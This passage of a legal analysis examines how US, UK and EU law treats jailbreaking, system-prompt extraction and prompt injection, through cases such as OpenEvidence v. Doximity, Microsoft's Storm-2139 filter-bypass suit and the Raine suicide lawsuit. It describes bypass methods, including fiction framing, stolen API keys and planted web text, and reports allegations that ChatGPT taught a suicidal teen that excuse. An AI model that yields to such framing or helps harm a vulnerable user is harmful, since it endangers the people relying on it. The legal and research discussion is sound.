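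OpenEvidence similarly alleged that Doximity executives and employees had posed as doctors, misused NPIs and tried to extract confidential information with prompt injection. Its lead lawyer, Stephen Broome, argued that existing legal principles applied even if the technology was new, since both trade secret law and the CFAA protect computer code. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection* also quotes him calling prompt injection one of the "most dangerous forms of cyberattack" on AI systems. But the CFAA protects computers from unauthorized access, not code as such, so calling a system prompt code doesn't show that anyone obtained it through unauthorized access.

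Doximity denied the allegations and asked the judge in September 2025 to dismiss the case, saying that OpenEvidence wanted to "use the courts to stifle fair competition", according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*. Doximity also countersued for defamation, false advertising and unfair business practices.

OpenEvidence later dropped its claim that Doximity had stolen trade secrets but kept its claims under the CFAA, for breach of contract and for unjust enrichment. In January 2026, Judge Richard Stearns allowed both sides' claims to go ahead, according to *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that draws on the trade publication Fierce Healthcare.

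The survival of OpenEvidence's CFAA claim against Doximity doesn't show that a jailbreak alone would be enough to support such a claim. When a defendant asks for a dismissal, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they could support a claim. Letting a claim continue is not a finding that anyone broke the law. OpenEvidence had also accused Doximity of using false credentials, which could support a CFAA claim without any prompt injection.

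OpenEvidence and Doximity settled in October 2026, while they were still exchanging evidence. *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) describes a dispute over corporate espionage and the impersonation of doctors, and reports that OpenEvidence was facing a deadline to hand over important messages. Both sides asked the court to dismiss all their claims permanently, so all three lawsuits ended without a final decision on whether prompt injection is unauthorized access.

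### Four kinds of user

How the Act applies to a person depends on both the jailbreak and what they did before typing it. The table compares Kilovaty's reading with the narrower one for four common situations.

| Situation | If a refusal counts as a gate | If only a barrier to entry counts |
|---|---|---|
| A user of a free public chatbot makes it break its role | Possible violation | Very unlikely to be a violation |
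| A user extracts a system prompt | Probable violation | Doubtful |
| A banned user returns under a new name | Probable violation | Probable violation if the service requires an account |
| A user gets in with false credentials | Probable violation | Probable violation if the credentials control entry |

If someone in Ohio got a shop's public chatbot to break role and swear, as Beauchamp did with DPD's in London, they would be using a service that required no password and let anyone type anything. They would obtain a few newly generated sentences, and the next customer would notice nothing. If *hiQ* is right about public websites, there was no access restriction for this user to bypass. The shop may have a claim under its terms if the user agreed to any, but it would struggle to show that someone broke into its computer. On Kilovaty's reading, the user deliberately got past a restriction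 and obtained information, which would be a misdemeanor, and only a prosecutor's discretion would prevent a charge.

Extracting a system prompt is harder to classify. Unlike a newly written answer, a system prompt exists before the user asks for it, and the operator has tried to hide it. That makes it much closer to information in the computer that the user isn't entitled to obtain.

Here too, the gate is hard to identify. OpenEvidence explained that its software combines the user's message with the system prompt and sends both to the model as a single command. A user who extracts the prompt therefore gets the model to repeat text it has already received, rather than opening a locked file. OpenEvidence had trained its model not to reveal the prompt, but the two readings differ on whether such training closes a gate.

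An operator can strengthen its position by keeping secrets out of the system prompt. If it stores customer records in a database that checks each user's permissions, and a user tricks the chatbot into fetching someone else's records, the comparison with SQL injection becomes a good one. The user has then used the chatbot to reach a part of the system that was closed to them.

When a banned user returns and jailbreaks an assistant, the ban may matter more than the jailbreak. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a company that kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its internet address. Pathway Medical cited the case for the rule that breaking a website's terms of use is not enough by itself to violate the Act. But the court ruled against Power Ventures on the ground that a person can violate the Act by continuing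 after the owner has explicitly withdrawn permission.

The same court later explained in *hiQ* that the Facebook data was behind a password, while the LinkedIn profiles were public. So a ban probably closes a gate if the chatbot requires an account, and may not if anyone can use it without logging in. The main problem is using a new name to get back in after the company has shut the person out. The pseudonym itself matters less, since the majority in *Van Buren* did not want to make criminals of people who use pseudonyms on Facebook. The argument against the banned user would be the same even if they returned only to ask for a recipe.

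A company that suspends a researcher for testing its safeguards may have a weak case under the Act at that point. If the researcher opens another account to finish the work, the company's case becomes much stronger, even though the second round of tests is no more harmful than the first. This gives researchers a reason to want companies to promise not to close their accounts, as Longpre and colleagues propose, as well as not to sue.

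**False credentials.** Using a stolen password to enter someone else's account is the clearest violation of the four, and a jailbreak adds little to it. Other kinds of false information are less clear. A wrong birthday on a registration form seldom affects whether a person gets in. OpenEvidence, however, gave its full version only to people who entered an NPI, at least among American users, which makes the requirement look like a gate. But the US government publishes NPIs in a searchable register, so a form that accepts any valid number without checking who typed it may be closer to Kerr's speed bump than to a gate.

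OpenEvidence said it offered the full version free to all healthcare providers, and Mullie was a licensed doctor. Pathway Medical pointed out that the terms of use seemed to allow for providers without an NPI. If the case had gone to trial, the court might have had to decide whether he had lied to get access he wasn't entitled to, or was entitled to access and had given a false number on a form that a Canadian couldn't fill in correctly.

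## Legal risks for people who jailbreak or publish

Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot is much more likely to lose an account than to face a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Nearly every jailbreak breaches a contract that the company can enforce without going to court.

### Contracts and bans

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid jailbreaking. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) prohibit bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations". Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, also ban "unsolicited safety testing", so a researcher can break the rules without bypassing any safeguard. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids jailbreaking and prompt injection "without prior authorization from Anthropic". ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, quotes a Google clause against "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" that exempts only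 Google's own testing programs.

Anthropic applies its policy to the customers of any business that builds on Claude. A person who jailbreaks a shop's chatbot may therefore break Anthropic's rules without knowing that Anthropic is involved. Those rules may not bind the person as a contract, however. US courts readily enforce terms that a user clicked to accept, but are more reluctant when the terms were only linked at the foot of a page. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a customer to terms linked in that way.

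The usual penalty is a warning or a ban. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* says the company uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for attempts to get around its safety protections. Repeated violations may lead Google to restrict the user's whole account. For someone who keeps their email and photographs there, this would be a far heavier penalty than losing access to a chatbot.

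Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of the year, up from 690,000 in the same months a year earlier (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025). These totals cover bans for every reason, including signing up from a country Anthropic doesn't serve, so they don't show how often the company catches jailbreakers.

An appeal appears to be worth filing. Users appealed 398,000 times in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or about one for every ten appeals. A year earlier, it had reversed about 1,000 bans against 35,000 appeals, or about one for every 35. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* says that users must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. The Safeguards team that enforces the policy also handles the appeals. OpenAI takes appeals through its support staff, and Google puts an appeal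 link in the notice of restriction.

A company could also sue a user for breach of contract. OpenAI's terms send most disputes with US consumers to private arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days, but either side may ask a court for an order to stop abuse of the service. The terms limit what OpenAI can owe a user to $100 or the past year's fees, whichever is greater, but don't limit what a user can owe OpenAI. A business or organization must also cover OpenAI's costs if someone else sues over that organization's use of the service, so a newsroom or university lab may take on more risk than a hobbyist.

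The company would still have to show what the breach cost it, and a single jailbreak rarely costs much. Contract claims over larger-scale conduct can be expensive. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment after losing to LinkedIn over the user agreement.

It is harder for a company to recover losses caused by bad publicity. X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had collected posts from the site and published critical reports about hate speech. X said the center had broken the site's terms and sought compensation for losing advertisers. In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the case as an attempt to punish the center for its speech, and X appealed. An AI company that sued over an embarrassing screenshot would face the same objection.

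### Copyright law and digital locks

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act bans circumvention, which means getting around the digital locks that protect copyrighted works. Congress added it in 1998, when film studios were worried about people breaking the encryption on DVDs. Software is a copyrighted work too, so a person who breaks a digital lock on a program can violate the section without copying anything.

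The section separately bans trafficking in circumvention tools. This covers making, offering or providing a technology or service if its main purpose is circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller markets it for circumvention. A person can violate this ban without circumventing any protection themselves. A willful violation for profit can bring up to five years in prison for a first offense.

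Every three years, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, the Librarian of Congress may exempt certain uses from the ban on circumvention. The Librarian cannot grant exemptions from the ban on trafficking in circumvention tools. Even a broad exemption for AI research would therefore protect only the people who do the testing, and anyone who gave them a tool would still be at risk.

In the 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption to test generative AI systems for outputs that were biased, sexually explicit or infringing. The final rule in the Federal Register (2024) records the refusal, but the reasoning favored jailbreakers. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register concluded that jailbreak prompting, as the researchers had described it, was unlikely to involve circumvention, as was opening a new account with valid credentials after a ban. Suzy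 Wilson, an official at the office, said that the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

The Register also found little evidence that section 1201 had stopped anyone. One team struggled to test Ernie, a chatbot made by the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated jailbreak attempts got its accounts suspended, but the team never said that fear of copyright law had held it back. Southen opened two more accounts after Midjourney banned him and finished the project, and there was no sign that Midjourney had threatened a claim under section 1201. The Register noted that Longpre and colleagues named no specific research that the section had deterred.

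This criticism is fair as far as section 1201 goes. It also fits Longpre and colleagues' complaint about bans, since the Register attributed the researchers' difficulties to the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. The Register feared that an exemption could even backfire by implying that similar work outside it was illegal.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises on these exemptions, disagreed on one point. It thought that using a jailbreak to get a system prompt would be circumvention if the developer had trained the model to keep the prompt secret. Readers of the CFAA are divided on the same question of whether a trained refusal is a barrier or only a tendency.

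A 2025 ruling on a different technology supports the Register's view. The publisher Ziff Davis had used robots.txt files to ask automated programs not to collect certain pages from its websites, and it accused OpenAI of circumventing those files. According to the lawyer Barry Sookman, Judge Stein rejected the claim and compared the files to a "keep off the grass" sign. People who jailbreak OpenAI's products could use the same argument that OpenAI won with.

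Jailbreakers could use only part of the argument about robots.txt, because a program can get past a robots.txt file by ignoring it, while a jailbreaker has to find words that work. But the statute covers a measure only if, in its ordinary operation, a person needs to apply some information or process with the owner's authority to gain access. Unlike a password, a refusal does not fit that description, because there is no authorized key for the user to supply.

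The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomes the Register's reading but points out that it is not an exemption. A court could disagree with it. Researchers who break encryption to study an AI system for something other than security, such as bias, probably still violate the section.

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the office published its proposals for the next round on October 28, 2026, and sorted the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until December 7 to submit evidence, opponents until February 22, 2027, and replies are due a month later. The resulting exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

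The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists the existing exemptions, all but one of which the Register of Copyrights intends to renew. Several are for "jailbreaking" in the older sense of the word, which applies to devices such as phones, televisions and voice assistants. Another is for good-faith security research, but it does little for people who test chatbots, because it requires either a lawfully acquired device or the permission of the system's owner, and a commercial chatbot runs on the company's machines.

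### What the Justice Department promised

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. Its announcement, *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, contains the definition of such research that Longpre and colleagues start from, which requires that a person act "solely" to test for or correct a security flaw. The department's example of bad faith is looking for flaws in order to extort the owner.

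Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) explains that prosecutors should decline to bring charges if the available evidence shows both that the conduct was good-faith research and that the person intended it to be. A dated test plan is evidence of both. Someone who was only having fun would find it hard to show that they acted "solely" for research, but may not need to, because under the same policy breaking a website's terms of service is not enough by itself to justify federal charges. The Justice Department gave the example of a person who embellishes a dating profile against the site's rules. A hobbyist who makes a chatbot swear has more in common with that person than with a security researcher.

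Legal experts quoted in Krebs on Security's *What Counts as “Good Faith Security Research?”* (2022) warned that defendants can't use the policy as a defense in court. It is the Justice Department's instruction to its own lawyers, so a judge has no duty to dismiss a case because a prosecutor ignored it. State prosecutors have their own computer crime laws and don't answer to the department. The policy also doesn't affect lawsuits by companies, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*. OpenEvidence could have sued its competitors even if federal prosecutors had considered them honest researchers.

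It is also unclear how much AI testing counts as research into a "security flaw". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that people also test models for discrimination, inaccuracy and offensive content, and that existing protections may not cover this work. A jailbreak that unlocks help with cyberattacks easily fits the definition, but one that exposes racial bias may not, even though the public might care about it just as much.

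The department has since archived the 2022 announcement under a notice that the information may be outdated. The policy itself is in the Justice Manual, the department's handbook for prosecutors, so archiving the announcement didn't repeal it. In *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) still treated it as one of researchers' main protections. But the department wrote the policy without Congress and can withdraw it the same way, so anyone relying on it would need to check the current manual.

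Xiao and colleagues worry more about fraud, which the policy doesn't cover. They had planned to test age-verification websites by giving participants disguises and various identity cards. After they dealt with the question of unauthorized access, the plan still required them to lie to the system, so laws against fraud and false identification became the main obstacle. Many jailbreaks also depend on a lie, such as a user's claim to be a nurse or a police officer.

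Few of those lies would amount to wire fraud, because that crime requires a scheme to get money or property, and a rude poem is neither. The risk is greater for someone who lies to extract a system prompt, because the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987) that a business's confidential information can be property. It is greater still for someone who tricks a dealer's chatbot into offering a discount and then tries to claim it.

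### When publishing is protected

People who post jailbreaks in the United States can rely on the First Amendment, which limits what the government may punish and what courts may forbid. It doesn't stop a company from closing an account over a post, and it doesn't release a person from a promise of confidentiality. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a source could seek damages from newspapers that had broken a promise not to print his name. A researcher who signs a non-disclosure agreement to enter a bounty program is in a similar position to those newspapers.

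The leading case on publishing a tool is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. Eight film studios sued under the trafficking ban in section 1201. The federal appeals court in New York agreed with Corley that computer code is speech, but upheld an order barring him from posting the program or knowingly linking to it. The court reasoned that code also makes computers perform tasks, and that Congress may regulate this function without intending to suppress any idea.

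The court contrasted code with a recipe, which has no effect until a person reads it, decides to use it and acts. A jailbreak prompt resembles both. It may be a page of ordinary English that anyone can read and criticize, but it also works when someone pastes it into a chat window without reading it. Most prompts are closer to the recipe because their output is usually more text, which a person still has to understand and act on. A script that automatically directs an AI agent to attack other people's computers is closer to DeCSS.

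Corley also lost because Congress had specifically banned distributing such tools. If the Register is right that jailbreak prompts don't circumvent anything, the trafficking ban doesn't cover them, and a company would need another law to get one taken down. But someone who posts a reliable method of extracting system prompts could be in Corley's position if the NTIA is right about those prompts.

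Publishing an extracted system prompt may infringe copyright, although quoting part of it in a critical article could be fair use. The prompt may also be a trade secret. Federal trade secret law allows reverse engineering but treats "misrepresentation" as an improper way to obtain a secret. Courts could reasonably disagree about whether telling software a false story is misrepresentation or just a way of testing the product.

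Journalists have some extra legal protection when they publish material from someone else's jailbreak. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), a radio host had broadcast a phone call that an unknown person had recorded illegally. The Supreme Court protected the host, who had no part in the recording, because the subject was of public concern. A reporter who asks a source to break into an account would lose that protection.

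A publisher becomes an accomplice to a crime only if they intend to help someone commit it. Under US law, knowing that some unidentified reader might misuse a method isn't enough, and advocating crime is protected unless the speaker intends to provoke imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. Someone who posts a jailbreak, explains why it works and removes the dangerous output falls well short of these standards.

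First Amendment protection is weaker for detailed instructions. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), relatives of three murder victims sued the publisher of a contract-killing manual that the murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the argument, that it meant to help such readers. The appeals court held that the First Amendment did not block the lawsuit. A federal statute also makes it a crime to teach someone to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the teacher intends the information to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient plans to use it for one.

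Legal risk therefore depends largely on the context in which someone shares a prompt. The same text could be lawful in a conference paper and criminal in a private message to someone who has just said they want to bomb a station. Asking for money, promising results and offering help to named customers all make intent easier to prove.

### Storm-2139 and the sale of access

Microsoft's case against a group it calls Storm-2139 concerns alleged misuse of customers' access keys as well as jailbreaking. Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in federal court in Virginia in December 2024. It alleged that they had collected keys belonging to paying customers of its Azure OpenAI service, including some that the customers had left exposed online. It also alleged that they had then built software that used the keys to reach OpenAI's image generator through Microsoft's servers and get around its filters.

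Microsoft said the group worked as a business in which some members created the tools, others adapted and supplied them, and customers used them to make prohibited images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants and said they lived in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

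Microsoft's claims included racketeering and violations of the CFAA and section 1201. If the defendants used stolen keys to gain access, the CFAA claim doesn't depend on whether a model's refusal counts as a barrier to access. The CFAA also makes it a separate offense to traffic in passwords or similar information with intent to defraud, which fits the sale of such access.

A person who posted only a method for getting past the filter, with no stolen keys, customers or images of real people involved, would have broken Microsoft's terms if they had agreed to them. The case offers little guidance on whether they would have done anything worse.

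### Content that is illegal even in a test

A tester who gets an AI system to generate child sexual abuse material can commit a serious crime. US federal law bans possessing or producing this material, including computer-generated images that a viewer could not tell apart from photographs of a real child. The law has no exception for testing an AI system. People charged with possession have a narrow defense if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without showing them to anyone else. This defense might protect a person who got such an image by accident, but a research program that sets out to produce the images cannot rely on it.

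Anthropic reports child sexual abuse material to the authorities, whether or not AI made it, and OpenAI reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse. Anthropic sent the center 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Most concerned files that matched known images, which users had presumably uploaded, so the number is a poor measure of jailbreaking. But a tester who generates such an image can't count on the company treating it as an experiment.

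Researchers have found ways to study child sexual abuse images without producing them. In 2023 a Stanford team looked for such images in LAION-5B, a huge public collection of links used to train image generators. The team compared digital fingerprints of the files with those of known images, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed the matches. Developers can test separately whether a model will produce adult sexual content and whether it can depict children. If it does both, they can infer that it is capable of making abuse images, but not whether a particular safeguard would have stopped it.

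In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorize AI developers and child protection groups, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce child abuse images. Authorized testers would not commit an offense by creating such an image during a test. Limiting the exception to authorized testers is sensible, since a general exception for anyone claiming to do research would be easy to abuse. Independent hobbyists would not be covered, so a hobbyist who finds such a flaw should stop and report the prompt rather than confirm the result.

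### The United Kingdom

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is easier to apply to a jailbreak than the CFAA is. Under the Act, it is an offense to make a computer perform any function in order to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. Using a program counts as access. A prosecutor could argue that the company consented to ordinary use of its model but not to use that defeats the safeguards, and that the user knew this from the terms. The maximum sentence is two years.

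British judges have also read the Act in a way that *Van Buren* makes difficult in the United States. In *Allison* (1999), an American Express employee who was allowed to look at certain customers' accounts looked at others and passed on details that led to fraud. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that permission to see some data is not permission to see other data of the same kind. But the case concerned existing accounts, so a court might hesitate to apply the decision to text that a chatbot writes on request.

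Publishers face a further risk because the Act makes it an offense to supply an "article", which includes any program or data in electronic form, believing that someone is likely to use it to commit a computer misuse offense. A prosecutor doesn't have to show that the supplier wanted this. If a jailbreak is unauthorized access, a person who posts a working prompt to a forum full of jailbreakers would have trouble denying that belief.

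Collecting dangerous answers from a chatbot can itself be an offense. Under the UK's Terrorism Act 2000, a person who collects information likely to be useful to a terrorist can go to prison for up to 15 years unless they have a reasonable excuse. Parliament has since specified that journalism and academic research can be reasonable excuses. A hobbyist who gets bomb instructions out of a chatbot to prove it is possible would have to persuade a court that curiosity or public safety was also a reasonable excuse.

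The Computer Misuse Act, as passed, has no defense for security research or the public interest. Security companies have campaigned for one for years, and in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a legal defense for researchers who find and report flaws, if they meet certain safeguards. Researchers will not have that defense unless Parliament changes the Act. A defense limited to people who report what they find would leave out those who jailbreak for fun or protest.

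### The European Union

A 2013 EU directive requires member countries to make it a crime to get into a computer system without the right to do so by "infringing a security measure", at least when the case is not minor. It also covers people who distribute hacking tools, but only if they intend the tools to be used for a crime. Someone who publishes a jailbreak as a warning therefore faces less legal risk under EU law than under UK law.

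Protection for researchers varies by country. Belgium has allowed people to look for security flaws without the owner's permission since 2023. They must do no more than necessary, quickly notify the owner and the national cybersecurity center, and get the center's consent before publishing. Portugal adopted a similar protection in December 2025. It excludes researchers who seek a financial benefit beyond their normal pay, and it bans certain methods, including social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access).

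Neither country designed its rules with chatbots in mind. A Belgian official might not regard a prompt that persuades a chatbot as evidence of a flaw in a computer system, and a company might argue that role-playing with a model is social engineering. The ban on social engineering makes more sense as protection for people, such as employees who would otherwise receive deceptive calls, and a user who tells a model a false story hasn't deceived an employee.

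The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and not to retaliate, legally or technically, for the testing or for publishing the results. The evaluators must follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. They lose the protection if they use their findings to threaten anyone.

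This comes close to the two promises Longpre and colleagues asked for, because it covers accounts as well as lawsuits. Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. However, the promise covers only evaluators whom the companies choose from among applicants, using criteria they publish. It would not protect someone who finds a jailbreak and posts it without having been chosen.

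### Likely claims and defenses

The table assumes that the person is in the United States, except where it mentions another country.

| Person | Act | Likely claim | Available defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | Jailbreaks their own session and posts a harmless screenshot | Account ban; in theory, breach of contract | Appeal against the ban; little or no financial loss to the company; free speech for the post |
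| Academic | Tests many harmful requests, then opens a new account after a ban | Another ban and breach of contract; possibly a CFAA claim for returning | A company safe harbor, if one applies; the Justice Department's policy, against federal CFAA charges only; in Belgium or Portugal, the national rules for researchers |
| Journalist | Publishes a jailbreak or system prompt that a source supplied | Copyright or trade secret claim over the system prompt; pressure to name the source | Free speech on a matter of public concern; fair use; no part in how the source obtained it |
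| Seller of tools | Sells a way past the filters that runs on stolen keys | CFAA, section 1201 and fraud claims; criminal charges, including for helping customers commit crimes | Very little; a seller of prompts alone, with no stolen keys, could argue that they are speech |

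## When companies bear the risk

Companies, as well as users and publishers, can face claims over a jailbreak. A customer may sue the business that runs a chatbot, and someone harmed by its answers may sue the company that trained the model. The company will often argue that a user tricked its software. That defense works well against a claim by that user, but much less well against a claim by anyone else.

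### Promises made by a chatbot

The best-known ruling against an operator did not involve a jailbreak. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's date, but it linked to a page with the opposite policy. Moffatt paid full fare and applied on time, and Air Canada refused the refund.

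Air Canada told a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the company was responsible for all information on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot. He ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

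The decision carries little authority. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described it as low-level and rather superficial in its analysis. Air Canada also never produced the contract terms it relied on, so a company with a clear disclaimer might do better. But Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) presents the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on companies' pre-programmed tools. Since January 2026, a California statute has also barred companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

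Moffatt won his claim for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a person to have reasonably relied on a false statement. Rivers thought the reliance was reasonable because a customer has no way to know that one part of a website is more accurate than another. Most jailbreakers would fail this test. For example, someone who has instructed a chatbot to agree with everything can't reasonably rely on its agreement.

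A jailbreaker might claim instead that the chatbot made a contract. Courts generally ask whether a reasonable person would have taken the offer seriously. In 1999 a federal court in New York used this test to rule against a man who tried to claim a fighter jet that Pepsi had jokingly offered in an advertisement.

Even an offer that looks serious may not bind a company that made it by mistake. In 2003 a Singapore retailer's website listed printers at S$66 that should have cost S$3,854. Six buyers ordered more than 1,600 of them, and the site's software confirmed the orders automatically. The courts held that there was no contract, because the buyers knew the price was an error. American courts can release a company from a contract based on a costly mistake if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, and someone who gets a car dealer's chatbot to promise a car for a dollar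 has done both.

A company can also cancel a deal for misrepresentation if the customer lied to get it, for example by claiming to be the manager to get a discount. It can do so even if it was careless to trust a chatbot with prices.

These rules depend more on what the customer knew than on whether a safeguard failed. Suppose a hotel's system prompt forbids discounts above 10%. A guest mentions, truthfully, that the hotel next door is cheaper, and the chatbot takes off 20%. The hotel would probably have to honor the offer, because the guest got past the safeguard without knowing it existed and 20% is an ordinary discount. If the guest had extracted the system prompt and then persuaded the chatbot to exceed the limit, the hotel could argue that the guest knew the offer was a mistake.

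A user's deception protects the operator much less against claims from other people. If a stranger talks an airline's assistant into revealing a passenger's travel plans, the passenger has deceived nobody and can still ask why the assistant was able to reveal them.

### The Munich ruling

The Munich Regional Court applied reasoning like Rivers's to Google in 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. According to Techdirt, the software had confused them with other companies, and none of the pages it cited made the connection. The court issued a temporary injunction. It treated the summaries as Google's own statements, unlike ordinary search results, which point to what other people have written. Google argued that users could check the results themselves, but the court did not accept that checking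 was the users' responsibility. Google has said it will appeal.

Nobody had tricked the software in that case, so the ruling does not settle who is responsible for a jailbroken answer. If a user makes a chatbot accuse a neighbor of theft and posts the result, the user has spread the accusation, while the company has shown it only to someone who knew where it came from. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim partly because the journalist who received ChatGPT's false answer did not believe it.

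The Munich reasoning applies more easily to hidden instructions. If someone plants text on a web page that makes Google's search assistant call a rival firm fraudulent, people who read the summary see Google's statement without knowing about the planted text. Google could blame whoever planted it, but Google chose to build its summaries from pages that anyone can write.

US companies have another possible defense in Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from most claims over content that someone else provided. Courts have not settled whether it covers text that a model composes, but a company can more easily argue that the user is the author of an answer when the user dictated more of it.

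Holding companies to their software's words could make some products too risky to sell. The security expert Bruce Schneier, whom Techdirt quotes, accepts that result. He thinks a company that won't stand by what its human or AI agents say doesn't deserve customers.

### The misuse defense in the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They claim that ChatGPT had a defective design and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers.

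OpenAI responded to the lawsuit in November 2025 by arguing that Adam's own use of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to any harm. Its filing cited his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*. OpenAI pointed out that its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm. It also accused him of breaking its rule against bypassing safeguards, and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*.

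The family's own complaint gives this defense some support. Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable* reads the complaint as showing that Adam routinely jailbroke the model by saying his questions were for fiction, but warns that a complaint presents only one side. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) likewise says that the complaint quoted his chats selectively, and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

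The *First Amended Complaint* by Edelson PC, the family's lawyers, gives a different account of how he got around the safeguards. It alleges that ChatGPT taught him the excuse by offering to help if he was asking for a piece of writing. When the chatbot later responded to a question with crisis resources, he said he was building a character, and it answered. By then he had repeatedly told it that he was suicidal. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that the chatbot's memory recorded his age.

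They trace this to decisions OpenAI made before Adam began using ChatGPT regularly. According to Edelson PC, in May 2024 OpenAI replaced an outright refusal to discuss self-harm with an instruction to keep the conversation going. If the allegations are true, Adam was far from the skilled attacker that the word "circumvention" suggests.

Breaking the terms of use doesn't settle a product liability case, because liability depends on what the maker should have expected rather than on what the user agreed to. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defense only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. A user's foreseeable mistakes may reduce the damages without defeating the claim.

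Courts have applied similar rules to much more obvious misuse. In 1980 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against Ford after a tire failed on a car that a drunk driver was driving at more than 100 miles an hour. Ford had marketed the car for its performance and should have expected that someone would drive it that fast.

"Unforeseeable" is therefore the hardest word in OpenAI's list to defend. Users had been getting around ChatGPT's refusals with invented stories since the first weeks after its release, and OpenAI's terms forbid bypassing safeguards, which implies that the company expected people to try.

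OpenAI may have a better argument about the design. Under one of California's tests for a defective design, a jury weighs the product's benefits against its risks and considers whether a safer design was feasible. OpenAI could say that refusing every story involving suicide would fail novelists, and that ending conversations abruptly could leave distressed people more alone. The family could reply that ChatGPT could have followed a narrower rule, with little harm to novelists, by no longer accepting the fiction excuse from a user who had already said he wanted to die.

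A court must first treat the chatbot as a product. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explains that doing so brings in a well-developed and demanding set of rules. In May 2025, in another case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let most claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The companies being sued later agreed to settle, so the case produced no verdict.

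The Raines have not had a trial either. In February, the San Francisco Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped their lawsuit with eleven others, over their objection, and paused all twelve until a judge could take charge. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, from November, describes families who do not yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

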